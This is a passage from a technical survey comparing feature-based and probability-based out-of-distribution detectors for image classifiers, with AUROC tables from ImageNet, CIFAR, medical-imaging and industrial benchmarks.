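| KNN | **90.64** | **92.96** | 80.18 | 82.40 | 81.57 | **93.16** | 71.10 | **90.18** |

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives KNN's average on CIFAR-100 over all six OOD datasets as 81.66%. KNN's near-OOD value is calculated from this average and its far-OOD value.

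A feature-based detector had the highest far-OOD AUROC of these five on all four benchmarks. On near-OOD data, each family had the top detector on two benchmarks. Plain Mahalanobis came last in every column, so whether features beat probabilities depended heavily on the choice of feature-based detector. Hybrids had the best results on ImageNet-1K. ReAct had AUROCs of 77.38% near and 93.67% far, and ASH, which removes small activations and rescales the rest before the head, had 78.17% and 95.74%. But on CIFAR-10, ASH had only 75.27% and 78.49%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best everywhere.

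In another version of the benchmark, covariate-shifted images, such as blurred photographs and drawings of the known classes, counted as in-distribution. The near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-1K fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors lost more than ten points. The classifier's accuracy on this wider in-distribution set was only 54.35%, so its low confidence on the shifted images was often justified.

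### Does the number of classes explain the ranking?

Subtracting the better of MSP and energy from each feature-based score gives its lead in points:

| Detector and shift | 10 classes | 100 classes | 200 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN, near-OOD | +2.61 | −0.73 | −1.77 | −4.92 |
| KNN, far-OOD | +1.75 | +2.63 | +2.30 | +0.71 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, near-OOD | +1.77 | −0.76 | −0.77 | +0.97 |
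| Relative Mahalanobis, far-OOD | +0.99 | +3.15 | −2.80 | −3.09 |

In the first row, KNN's lead on near-OOD data shrinks and then reverses as the number of classes grows, which fits the conjecture well. The other rows show no such steady trend.

Even the differences across the first row have several possible causes. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the architecture, image size, number of training images and far-OOD datasets stay the same, but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and accuracy on it is 18 points lower. Between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the image resolution and every OOD dataset except textures change. Between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, the OOD datasets stay the same, but the network changes from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50.

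Lee and Kang's results help with this last problem because they include a ResNet-18 trained on all 1,000 classes. Its near-OOD AUROC was 66.17% with KNN and 72.44% with MSP, a gap of 6.27 points, compared with 1.77 points for the ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes. The larger network therefore did not cause KNN's decline. On far-OOD data, KNN trailed energy by about 3 points. The additional classes could explain KNN's decline, but 1,000 classes are also harder for a small network to learn, and that alone could make its features less useful.

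KNN's success on CIFAR-10 may also depend less on its use of features than it seems. Park and colleagues divided every feature vector by its length, as KNN does, before passing it to the classifier head, and then computed MSP as usual. On CIFAR-10, this raised MSP's average AUROC over all six OOD datasets from 89.83% to 92.01%, close to KNN's 92.19%. Ignoring feature length therefore removes most of KNN's lead, even though MSP still doesn't compare inputs with individual training images.

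Dividing features by their length can hurt detection in other settings. On ImageNet-200, it barely changed MSP's score, from 87.41% to 87.65%, but reduced energy's from 87.51% to 64.92%. Longer features usually produce larger logits, so normalization removes part of what energy measures. Park and colleagues got better results on ImageNet-200 by dividing by only a fractional power of the length.

### The Mahalanobis score after 2023

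Feature normalization has changed the comparison most for the Mahalanobis score. Zhang and colleagues used the original version. Lee and Kang tested Mahalanobis++, the version with unit-length features, on the same ResNet-50 and the same OOD datasets:

| Detector on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (Zhang and colleagues) | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Mahalanobis++ (Lee and Kang) | 72.27% | 93.40% |
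| MSP (Lee and Kang) | 76.01% | 84.56% |

The two teams each wrote their own code, but their near-OOD results for MSP, energy and ViM differ by only 0.01 points, so different test procedures are unlikely to explain a 17-point gain. Normalization moved Mahalanobis from last place to well above MSP on far-OOD data, but Mahalanobis still scored below MSP on near-OOD data.

The normalized score, Mahalanobis++, also beat KNN in every case that Müller and Hein considered. Lee and Kang found the same on all 11 of their ImageNet networks, even though they favored KNN by choosing its $k$ on the test sets. On CIFAR-100, where they trained six convolutional architectures, KNN was better on near-OOD data (78.00% against 75.38%) and Mahalanobis++ was better on far-OOD data (81.23% against 80.05%).

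*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) also reverses part of the 2023 ranking. It takes its test images from ImageNet's own validation set and compares 21 detectors on eight classifiers. For every classifier, some version of the Mahalanobis score was the best detector or within 2.3 points of the best. Detectors that reshape activations or weights, such as ReAct and ASH, were the weakest. Still, no detector worked well on any classifier; the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%.

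Some apparent detector errors are errors in the test data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cleaned 11 test datasets, and the average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The drop ranged from 0.7 to 25.1 points across datasets, so differences of a few points between detectors may not be reliable.

### The same detectors on different networks

Lee and Kang tested 11 networks, from a small MobileNet to recent vision transformers, all trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. Together they represent ImageNet classifiers better than one ResNet-50 can. The last two columns of the following table show each detector's lowest and highest AUROC on a single network, averaged equally over the five OOD datasets.

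| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Worst network | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.17% | 85.24% | 77.50% | 89.43% |
| Energy | 71.75% | 78.52% | 52.52% | 90.38% |
| GEN | 79.89% | 90.09% | 80.66% | 91.98% |
| KNN | 76.05% | 89.66% | 69.19% | 92.67% |
| ViM | 76.86% | 91.20% | 70.72% | 94.40% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.93% | 92.28% | 72.01% | 94.53% |
| VarRatio | 81.98% | 93.82% | 81.45% | 94.58% |

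GEN and ViM had the same help in tuning as KNN above, so all three methods' figures are somewhat optimistic. Even so, GEN, which uses only probabilities, came within 0.04 points of Mahalanobis++ on near-OOD data, though it scored about 2 points lower on far-OOD data.

Energy's AUROC varied by almost 38 points. It was lowest for a ResNet-50 with the weights that the software library torchvision calls V2, where energy was almost useless as a detector. With the older V1 weights, which differ only in their training recipe, the same architecture gave energy an AUROC of 83.62%. MSP fell much less between V1 and V2, from 81.14% to 77.50%, while Mahalanobis++ rose from 84.94% to 87.56%. This fits the earlier point that the usual training loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, and that level affects energy but not MSP.

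ReAct, which ends with an energy score, failed in the same way, falling from 86.90% on V1 to 54.28% on V2. Zhang and colleagues had already seen ReAct and ASH degrade on vision transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did better on vision transformers than on ResNets. They suspected that researchers had designed most post-hoc detectors around convolutional networks.

Changing how a network is trained can also improve detection. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training on ImageNet-1K with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 78.17% to 82.16% and that of MSP from 76.02% to 77.49%. The 4-point gain for ASH is larger than most gaps between good detectors on the same network.

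### Can the features predict which detector will win?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether measurements of a network can predict how detectors rank on it. They compared 22 detectors on VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned from existing weights. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet.

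One study used a clustering algorithm, rather than judgment by eye, to sort OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. The sorting was based on each dataset's distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. House numbers fell in the mid group for the CIFAR networks and the far group for TinyImageNet.

They then ranked the detectors by AUGRC and used statistical tests to find the groups that tied for first. AUGRC is the share of images that a system accepts but gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower values are better. An accepted OOD image counts as wrong. Their OOD comparisons left out ID images that the classifier had misclassified, so flagging those didn't improve a detector's score.

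| Shift | Most frequent winners on VGG-13 | Most frequent winners on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, maximum logit | no single family |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of the features with the class means. Reconstruction error, like Residual, measures the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training features, and pNML uses the classifier's outputs to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier count fDBD and NNGuide as feature-based, but both also use the classifier head, so they are hybrids in this report's terms. fDBD measures distances to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide combines energy with similarity to the nearest training features. So on the convolutional networks, logit-based detectors performed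 best on near-OOD data, and detectors that use feature geometry alongside or instead of logits performed best as the shift grew.

Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it was rarely in the winning group. On ImageNet networks, it was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other detector. Its strong ImageNet results therefore do not carry over to small networks trained on small images.

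Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether networks with similar feature geometry also produce similar detector rankings. They described each network by eight measurements of neural collapse, such as how tightly each class clusters and how well the class means line up with the head's weights. Across pairs of networks, differences in these measurements correlated with differences in detector rankings at 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the kind of network and training. Controlling for performance on ID data lowered the range to 0.32 to 0.59, so differences in performance did not fully explain the association. Scores based on class means and class boundaries generally did better when the features had collapsed more.

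They then built a predictor that uses the eight measurements to shortlist promising detectors. They trained it on the VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. They scored each shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the list and the best of all 22.

| Choice of detector | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM, the best fixed choice | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
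| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduced regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, but this overstates its practical value. The lists contained about eight detectors, and regret counts only the best of them, which a user without OOD data cannot identify. A random list of eight gives more than half of the improvement. The predicted list did better than a random list for ResNet-18, but was only about as good as one on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers. Users therefore cannot yet rely on these measurements to choose a detector for most current networks.

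*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolates the effect of training more strictly by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, no detector was best for all recipes. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the original recipe's accuracy, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularization.

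### Where probabilities still win

Lee and Kang's results for individual networks show more precisely where MSP still outperforms Mahalanobis++. The networks below are ordered by a ratio that Lee and Kang computed on the training images. The ratio is the variance of an image's squared distances to all the class means, divided by its squared distance to the nearest mean. A high ratio suggests that the classes are compact and far apart.

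| Network | Ratio | Near-OOD: MSP | Near-OOD: Mahalanobis++ | Far-OOD: MSP | Far-OOD: Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-L | 6.2 | **74.71%** | 63.72% | **84.12%** | 77.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 9.5 | **72.44%** | 69.29% | 82.32% | **90.25%** |
| ResNet-50 V1 | 24.0 | **76.01%** | 72.27% | 84.56% | **93.40%** |
| ViT-B/16 SWAG | 189.2 | 80.65% | **84.92%** | 89.69% | **95.61%** |
| ViT-B/16 | 297.4 | 73.52% | **81.32%** | 85.33% | **93.10%** |
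| SwinV2-B | 375.4 | 83.13% | **86.00%** | 90.36% | **96.60%** |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 485.6 | 77.42% | **85.33%** | 84.30% | **95.11%** |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 606.0 | 85.26% | **91.10%** | 92.21% | **96.81%** |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1,123.2 | 78.27% | **82.09%** | 81.72% | **92.25%** |
| Swin-B | 1,603.4 | 74.91% | **82.35%** | 82.29% | **92.44%** |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 1,622.5 | 72.58% | **80.92%** | 80.78% | **91.99%** |

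Mahalanobis++ won on 10 of the 11 networks for far-OOD data and on eight for near-OOD data. Three of those eight, SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B/16 and ConvNeXtV2-B, were also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the SSB-hard images, so their training data may have included these supposedly unseen classes. Excluding those three, Mahalanobis++ won on five of the remaining eight networks for near-OOD data.

A feature-based detector can therefore win even when the training data has many classes and varied images. Differences in the number or variety of classes can't explain why MSP won on only some of these networks, because all of them had learned the same 1,000 varied classes.

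Compact features may be part of the explanation. MSP won on near-OOD data for exactly the three networks with the lowest ratios, and the rank correlation between the ratio and the near-OOD lead of Mahalanobis++ is about 0.75. The two versions of ResNet-50, which share an architecture, show the same pattern. This evidence supports the idea that compact features help better than the single-domain results do, since the within-class share predicted almost nothing there. But it comes from only 11 networks that differ in many other ways, and the ratio measures how a network arranges its features, not how much the images vary.

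MSP's remaining advantage also depends on the feature-based detector ignoring the distances to the other classes. VarRatio, which uses the variance of those distances, beat MSP on near-OOD data for every ImageNet network except MobileNetV3-L. On CIFAR-100, the output-based energy score still did better than the feature-based detectors on near-OOD data. Its AUROC, averaged over the six convolutional architectures, was 78.53%, compared with 76.54% for VarRatio and 75.38% for Mahalanobis++. On far-OOD data, energy did worse, with 76.98% compared with 82.84% for VarRatio and 81.23% for Mahalanobis++.

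On natural images, probability-based detectors outperform feature-based ones mainly on near-OOD data with convolutional networks, especially small networks and those trained from scratch on small images. On far-OOD data, a well-chosen feature-based detector usually does better, whether there are ten classes or 1,000.

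## What medical-imaging benchmarks show

Medical studies before 2025 were mixed on whether a detector should use features or probabilities. Their results depended heavily on what made an image unfamiliar.

### Mixed results before 2025

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on frontal and lateral chest X-rays, photographs of the back of the eye, and stained slides of lymph nodes. It considered three reasons to reject an image. The image may be unrelated to the task, like a hand X-ray given to a chest classifier. It may be incorrectly prepared, like a side view given to a classifier of frontal views. Or it may show a disease missing from the training data.

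The most accurate detectors overall were the Mahalanobis score and a small binary classifier that learned to separate ID features from OOD features. Both use features, and both were set up using OOD images from different datasets than the test images. Five years before *OpenMIBOOD*, Cao and colleagues noticed that their ranking was almost the opposite of an earlier one on natural images, even though they had reused that study's code for the methods the two studies shared. On chest X-rays with unseen diseases, however, no detector was significantly more accurate than guessing across all the repeated trials.

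Images of the wrong body part are much easier to detect. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested a chest X-ray classifier on X-rays of other body parts from three datasets. The Mahalanobis score had AUROCs of 97.3%, 98.5% and 98.8%, clearly higher than those of the maximum logit and energy scores.

Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the Mahalanobis score could lose its advantage on medical images. They first confirmed that it was the best single-network detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers. They then trained two-class networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. One network learned to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, and X-rays with fractures were the OOD data. The other learned to tell cloudy areas in the lung from fluid around it, and the OOD data showed fractures or pneumonia.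 The AUROCs, averaged over three training runs, were as follows:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, house numbers | Chest X-rays, fractures | Chest X-rays, fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| ODIN | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |

On chest X-rays with two classes, Mahalanobis scored almost ten points below MSP in one test and was barely better than guessing in the other. It should have done well if few classes and uniform images were what a feature-based detector needed. Berger and colleagues suspected that the layer they used, with 401,408 activations, was too large for the method, but reducing its size made detection slightly worse. A two-dimensional map of the features suggested that detection was poor because the fracture images overlapped with the known classes, which also overlapped with each other.

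ODIN's success came entirely from its small pixel changes. Without them, its AUROC on fractures was 67.8%, the same as MSP's, as expected with two classes.

### When a histogram is enough

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) asked whether detectors need a neural network. They trained one network to outline lung nodules in CT scans and another to outline a type of benign tumour in brain MRI. They then built 13 tests using different scanners, patients and body regions, as well as artificial distortions.

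The paper's own detector counts how many points in a scan have each level of brightness, compresses this histogram slightly with PCA, and measures the distance to the nearest training histogram. It does not use the network. The table compares it with two detectors that do. One summarises the network's features by their singular values and finds the nearest training scan. The other uses the entropy of the output probabilities. The figures are the share of OOD scans that each detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of ID scans.

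| OOD scans | Histogram | Network features | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI from another scanner | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| MRI with a different type of brain tumour | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| CT of the head instead of the chest | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| CT of the liver instead of the chest | 51% | 13% | 78% |
| CT of patients with COVID-19 | 54% | 75% | 87% |
| CT from other scanners | 88% | 89% | 83% |

When Vasiliuk and colleagues averaged the CT and MRI results, the histogram detector, which counts bright and dark points, missed 25% of OOD scans and the feature-based detector missed 31%. Entropy, the probability-based detector, missed about 80%. The feature-based detector was far better than entropy, but most of its success was on shifts that the histogram detector could also detect.

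The brain-tumour test shows how hard it is to separate the effects of disease from those of equipment. Vasiliuk and colleagues used only one type of MRI, from the scanner model that had produced the training scans. The histograms still separated the two sets perfectly, so some difference in brightness remained. A detector can therefore score 100% on a test for unfamiliar disease by responding to how the scans were recorded or processed.

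### The three OpenMIBOOD tasks

Gutbrod and colleagues assembled 14 datasets around three classification tasks. The training images came from MIDOG (tissue), PhaKIR (surgery) and OASIS-3 (brain MRI).

| | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 3: dividing cells, look-alikes, other tissue | 7: six instruments, no instrument | 2: healthy, Alzheimer's disease |
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | R(2+1)D, a video network |
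| F1 score on ID test data | 81.88 | 80.08 | 73.65 |
| ID test data | 251 small crops | 427 video frames | 181 scans |
| Covariate shift | two other scanners | medium or heavy smoke | another scanner, T2-weighted MRI |
| Near-OOD | six other tumour types, in seven groups | other instruments in three kinds of operation | stroke, brain tumours, CT |
| Far-OOD | cervical and breast cells with other stains | bowel polyps, eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

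The F1 score combines the share of a class's images that the network correctly identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. All three networks were useful but far from perfect.

Gutbrod and colleagues trained one network per task, starting from weights learned on ImageNet or, for the brain scans, on video clips. They randomly split the tissue slides 80–10–10 and the brain scans 70–15–15 into training, validation and test data. For the surgical task, they used four operations for training, one for validation and one for testing.

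Many of the 24 detectors have adjustable constants. For each task, the team pooled validation images from all the near-OOD datasets and chose the values that worked best on them. The test images were different but came from the same datasets, so the detectors with adjustable constants were partly tuned to the shifts they were tested on.

The near-OOD AUROCs for six detectors were as follows:

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average |
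|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 62.67% | 81.14% | 98.40% | 80.74% |
| Residual | 65.78% | 76.99% | 96.70% | 79.82% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.21% | 76.48% | 96.15% | 78.61% |
| KNN | 61.63% | 55.44% | 97.66% | 71.58% |
| MSP | 55.90% | 50.16% | 53.50% | 53.19% |
| Energy | 56.85% | 40.18% | 49.39% | 48.81% |

MDSEns ranked first overall, with an average of 96.14%. It combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, but it uses OOD images to learn how to weight the layers. ViM, a hybrid, came second but was still not ready for use. Its average FPR@95 was 48.79%, so catching 95% of near-OOD images would mean rejecting about half of all ordinary ones. MSP's average FPR@95 was 91.71%.

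Gutbrod and colleagues also ran the same detectors on ImageNet. They reported averages for each detector family on the medical tasks, and the corresponding ImageNet averages can be calculated from their results for individual detectors. The second row leaves out MDSEns.

| Family, near-OOD | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 66.08% | 70.68% | 92.08% | 63.69% |
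| Feature-based without MDSEns | 60.93% | 65.40% | 90.60% | 65.53% |
| Hybrid | 57.18% | 50.71% | 69.86% | 74.38% |
| Probability-based | 55.81% | 49.45% | 52.13% | 76.10% |

Feature-based detectors led on all three medical tasks and came last on ImageNet. SCALE, a hybrid that rescales features before computing energy, was the best near-OOD detector on ImageNet, at 81.36%, but averaged 59.67% on the medical tasks. Choosing a medical detector by its ranking on natural images would therefore have been a mistake here.

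Gutbrod and colleagues suspected that few classes and low variance caused this contrast. They also noted that their benchmarks cover only classification, and they suggested comparing input images directly with the training set, as the histogram detector does.

### Do class count and pixel variance explain the gaps?

The feature-based family led the probability-based family by 10.3 points on tissue (three classes), 21.2 on surgery (seven) and 40.0 on brain MRI (two). A small number of classes does not seem to be the main cause of the gap, because surgery had the most classes but tissue had the smallest gap. Leaving out MDSEns reduces the gaps to 5.1, 15.9 and 38.5 points but doesn't change their order.

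The probability-based detectors performed close to chance on every task, with averages between 49% and 56%. The surgical network's seven logits were no more useful for detection than the brain-scan network's two. The gap between the two types of detector therefore varied across tasks mostly because the feature-based average varied, from 66% to 92%.

Pixel variance does not predict the size of the gap any better. The tissue and surgical images had almost the same pixel variance, but the gap was twice as large on the surgical images.

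Class count and variance may still matter. The three tasks also differ in their networks, amounts of training data and OOD datasets, and three results are too few to separate the possible causes. A comparison within a single task can hold most of these factors constant.

### Changed equipment and unseen disease

The tissue task allows such a comparison. Two of its seven near-OOD groups, domains 5 and 7, came from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure as the training images. Only the type of tumour was new. The other five groups also had new tumour types, but with differences in the equipment or the staining as well. The network and the ID test images were the same throughout. Averaging the results for individual domains from Gutbrod and colleagues gives the following AUROCs:

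| Detector | New tumour type, same equipment | New tumour type, other equipment or staining |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 59.7% | 68.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| KNN | 56.9% | 63.5% |
| Energy | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| MSP | 56.9% | 55.5% |

When only the tumour type changed, all five detectors were within three points of each other. When the equipment or staining changed too, the three feature-based detectors improved by six to nine points, while MSP and energy got slightly worse. Much of the feature-based detectors' advantage on tissue therefore seems to come from detecting how a laboratory prepared or scanned the slides.

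A change of scanner alone helped Mahalanobis less than this might suggest. On the two covariate-shift groups, where the tumour type stayed the same, it had an AUROC of 58.6%, compared with 53.4% for MSP. This 5.2-point lead is still larger than the one-point difference for new tumours on familiar equipment. But the groups also differ in which tumours and machines they contain, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of equipment.

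The brain scans show a much stronger effect of equipment. The first two rows of the next table show shifts that leave the patients and diagnoses essentially the same:

| OOD brain scans | Mahalanobis | KNN | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of MRI, another scanner | 92.62% | 97.56% | 54.54% |
| CT instead of MRI | 100% | 100% | 47.94% |
| MRI of stroke patients | 94.65% | 96.25% | 63.28% |
| MRI of patients with large brain tumours | 93.80% | 96.71% | 49.29% |

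The high AUROCs for stroke and tumours do not establish how well features reveal unseen diseases. The stroke scans came from 29 outside patient groups, and the tumour scans came from a public collection with its own processing. KNN detected a new scanner even better than it detected either disease, so an unknown share of its success could be due to differences in how the scans were produced. Measuring the effect of the diseases would require stroke and tumour scans from the machines that produced the training data.

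Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, list seven ways in which a medical image can differ from the training data:

- the imaging technique
- the body part
- the angle of view
- the image quality
- the recording and processing procedure
- the group of patients
- the disease or other target

Only the last of these corresponds to the new object classes in near-OOD tests on natural images. Medical and natural-image benchmarks therefore differ in the typical kind of shift as well as the kind of image.

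This also helps to reconcile the earlier studies. The Mahalanobis detector worked very well on knee images given to a chest classifier, but Berger's team found it weak on unseen findings in chest X-rays from the same collection as the training data. Yang and colleagues' single-domain experiments showed the same pattern. Few classes and uniform images are apparently not enough for feature-based detectors to outperform probability-based ones, since they did not do so on unseen chest findings.

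### Features can fail on surgical images

Feature-based detectors are not reliable even when the images are obviously different. The far-OOD data for the surgical network were close-up images of bowel polyps and microscope videos of eye surgery:

| Detector | Bowel polyps | Eye surgery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 83.53% | 60.10% | 71.82% |
| Residual | 48.33% | 66.30% | 57.31% |
| ViM | 50.04% | 60.64% | 55.34% |
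| Mahalanobis | 40.20% | 62.75% | 51.47% |
| KNN | 31.22% | 44.28% | 37.75% |
| MSP | 28.45% | 36.56% | 32.51% |

KNN ranked more than two thirds of the polyp images as more ordinary than a typical image from a gallbladder operation. ODIN, which is probability-based, was the best of these detectors. It averaged 54.23% on near-OOD data across the three tasks, so it is not a general solution. But the example shows that feature-based detectors do not always beat probability-based ones on medical images with few classes.

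Gutbrod and colleagues' split of the surgical data may have lowered many of these scores. All 427 ID test frames came from a single operation that was not used in training. The patient and lighting were different, so these frames were somewhat unusual themselves, and a detector had to score them as less unusual than the OOD images.

The smoke test suggests that detector scores depend partly on which operation a frame comes from. The frames with medium smoke came from five operations, four of which had also supplied the training data. On these frames, the AUROC was 38.25% for Mahalanobis, 24.01% for KNN and 23.77% for MSP. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the poor results to the smoke being faint and often away from the instrument. Faint smoke would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one near 24%. Smoky frames from a familiar operation probably resemble the training images more than clear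 frames from a new operation do. Heavy smoke outweighed this effect for Mahalanobis, which reached 73.84%, but KNN still had only 44.09%.

A hospital would face the same problem, since every new operation involves a new patient. Detectors that look good on random frames from known operations could raise too many alarms on the next one. It would be useful to repeat the surgical benchmark with ID test frames from many unseen operations, and with smoky and clear frames from the same operations.

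### How much the medical gaps can bear

Gutbrod and colleagues used one network per task, each with a single random seed. Lee and Kang found that energy's AUROC varied widely between ImageNet networks, so its weak results on the medical tasks might partly reflect the three particular networks used.

Tuning constants on known shifts could favour detectors with more constants. This doesn't affect the most important comparison, between Mahalanobis and MSP, because neither had anything to tune. On near-OOD data, Mahalanobis led MSP by 7.3 points on tissue, 26.3 on surgery and 42.7 on brain MRI.

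The ID test sets are small. With 181 ID scans, an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about two points, even with unlimited OOD scans. The error is slightly smaller for the 251 tissue crops. There are 427 surgical frames, but frames from the same operation resemble each other, so they provide less independent information than 427 unrelated images would. The ranking of ViM, Residual and Mahalanobis is therefore uncertain, but small samples alone do not explain the large gaps on surgery and brain MRI. The far-OOD heart and abdomen collections had only 30 and 20 scans, and the team used part of each for validation.

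Each near-OOD average weights every dataset equally, so CT makes up a third of the brain-scan average, even though telling CT from MRI requires no medical knowledge. A benchmark with more unseen diseases and fewer equipment changes would probably show smaller gaps.

### Repeating the comparison with other data

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, ran 22 existing detectors on the three *OpenMIBOOD* networks, on ImageNet and on ICONIC-444, a large set of industrial images. The industrial networks classified images from four tasks, named Almond, Wheat, Kernels and Food-grade. Besides near-OOD and far-OOD data, the team added "extreme-OOD" images, such as everyday photographs for the surgical network and handwritten digits for ImageNet. Averages over all three groups were as follows:

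| Detector | Medical | Industrial | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 83.51% | 95.31% | 89.83% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 84.09% | 96.12% | 89.88% |
| KNN | 75.52% | 92.47% | 85.64% |
| MSP | 57.82% | 73.06% | 77.94% |
| GEN | 57.87% | 74.34% | 87.33% |
| Energy | 55.10% | 67.26% | 41.68% |

Krumpl and colleagues reproduced the medical result, but the test was not fully independent because they used the same trained networks as Gutbrod's team. They did not reproduce the reported reversal on natural images. Mahalanobis beat MSP by almost 12 points on ImageNet, even without normalized features. Krumpl and colleagues used the newer V2 weights for ResNet-50, while Gutbrod and colleagues had found Mahalanobis weak with the standard *OpenOOD* network. The extra digit and clothing images also make a high ImageNet average easier to reach. Still, the contrast between medical and natural images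 now seems partly due to the older ImageNet network.

Feature-based detectors also had a large advantage on the industrial images, which are uniform but not medical. This fits the idea that image uniformity matters, but the advantage did not hold for every task. On the Wheat task, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 98.64% and MSP had 39.86%. On the Food-grade task from the same collection, energy (94.09%) and MSP (90.61%) did better than Mahalanobis (88.96%).

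### Medical foundation models

*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds without a trained classifier. It used two large frozen networks, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, which had learned to match medical images with text.

A text-based detector compares an image with written descriptions of the known classes, applies a softmax to the similarities and uses the largest value as its confidence. This method is the closest equivalent of MSP. The feature-based alternative fits a single Gaussian to the features of ID images and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a test image's features from it. The chest X-ray figures below are from the eight-description version of the test.

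| OOD images | UniMedCLIP: text | UniMedCLIP: Mahalanobis | BioMedCLIP: text | BioMedCLIP: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, near-OOD | 47.25% | 80.48% | 40.08% | 72.97% |
| Brain MRI with tumours | 38.90% | 51.60% | 56.30% | 72.70% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 78.43% | 99.97% | 54.50% | 95.67% |
| Everyday photographs | 84.62% | 100% | 69.58% | 100% |
| Unseen findings in chest X-rays | 54.18% | 62.00% | 57.05% | 53.16% |

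Feature-based detectors did better in nine of the ten comparisons. However, the text-based detector was at a disadvantage on tissue because all ten descriptions were synonyms for the same class, so a high softmax value showed only that one wording fitted better than the others.

On the tissue images, frozen features from UniMedCLIP gave an AUROC of 80.48%, although that network had never learned to separate dividing cells from look-alikes. *OpenMIBOOD* used the same seven OOD groups, and Mahalanobis reached only 63.21% there on the features of a ResNet-50 trained for that task. The ID test sets differed in size and the networks differ in many ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but it is consistent with the argument that training on a narrow task can remove information that a detector needs.

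Feature-based detectors can still be unreliable when they use a foundation model. With UniMedCLIP, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 51.60% on brain tumours, which is close to guessing. CLASP, Islam and colleagues' own detector, adds features from selected earlier layers and similarities to text, and it reached 99.97%. The ID scans showed healthy brains from OASIS-3 and the tumour scans came from another collection, so the near-perfect result may again partly reflect differences in recording or processing.

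On chest X-rays, the researchers compared eight detectors with two sets of descriptions and both foundation models. The known classes were normal lungs and pneumonia. Mahalanobis and CLASP easily detected children's X-rays and everyday photographs, but no detector in the main comparison had an AUROC above 66.44% on findings other than pneumonia. Unseen diseases in otherwise ordinary chest X-rays were still hard to detect in 2026, six years after every detector tested by Cao and colleagues failed on them.

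## Choosing a layer and tuning without knowing the shift

Most feature-based detectors use the penultimate layer, but a network has dozens of earlier layers whose features could be used instead. Early layers respond to colour, edges and texture in small patches of the image. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas, and training shapes them to separate the classes. A new stain or scanner changes colour and texture directly, so the change may show clearly in an early layer's features even if it hardly affects those of the penultimate layer.

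The information that late layers keep depends on the task. The surgical network of Gutbrod and colleagues learned to recognise instruments and based its predictions mostly on the parts of the image containing them. Its late features therefore probably contain little information about faint smoke elsewhere in the image. Gutbrod and colleagues expect smoke to have a stronger effect on a network that classifies organs, because smoke can hide an organ's surface.

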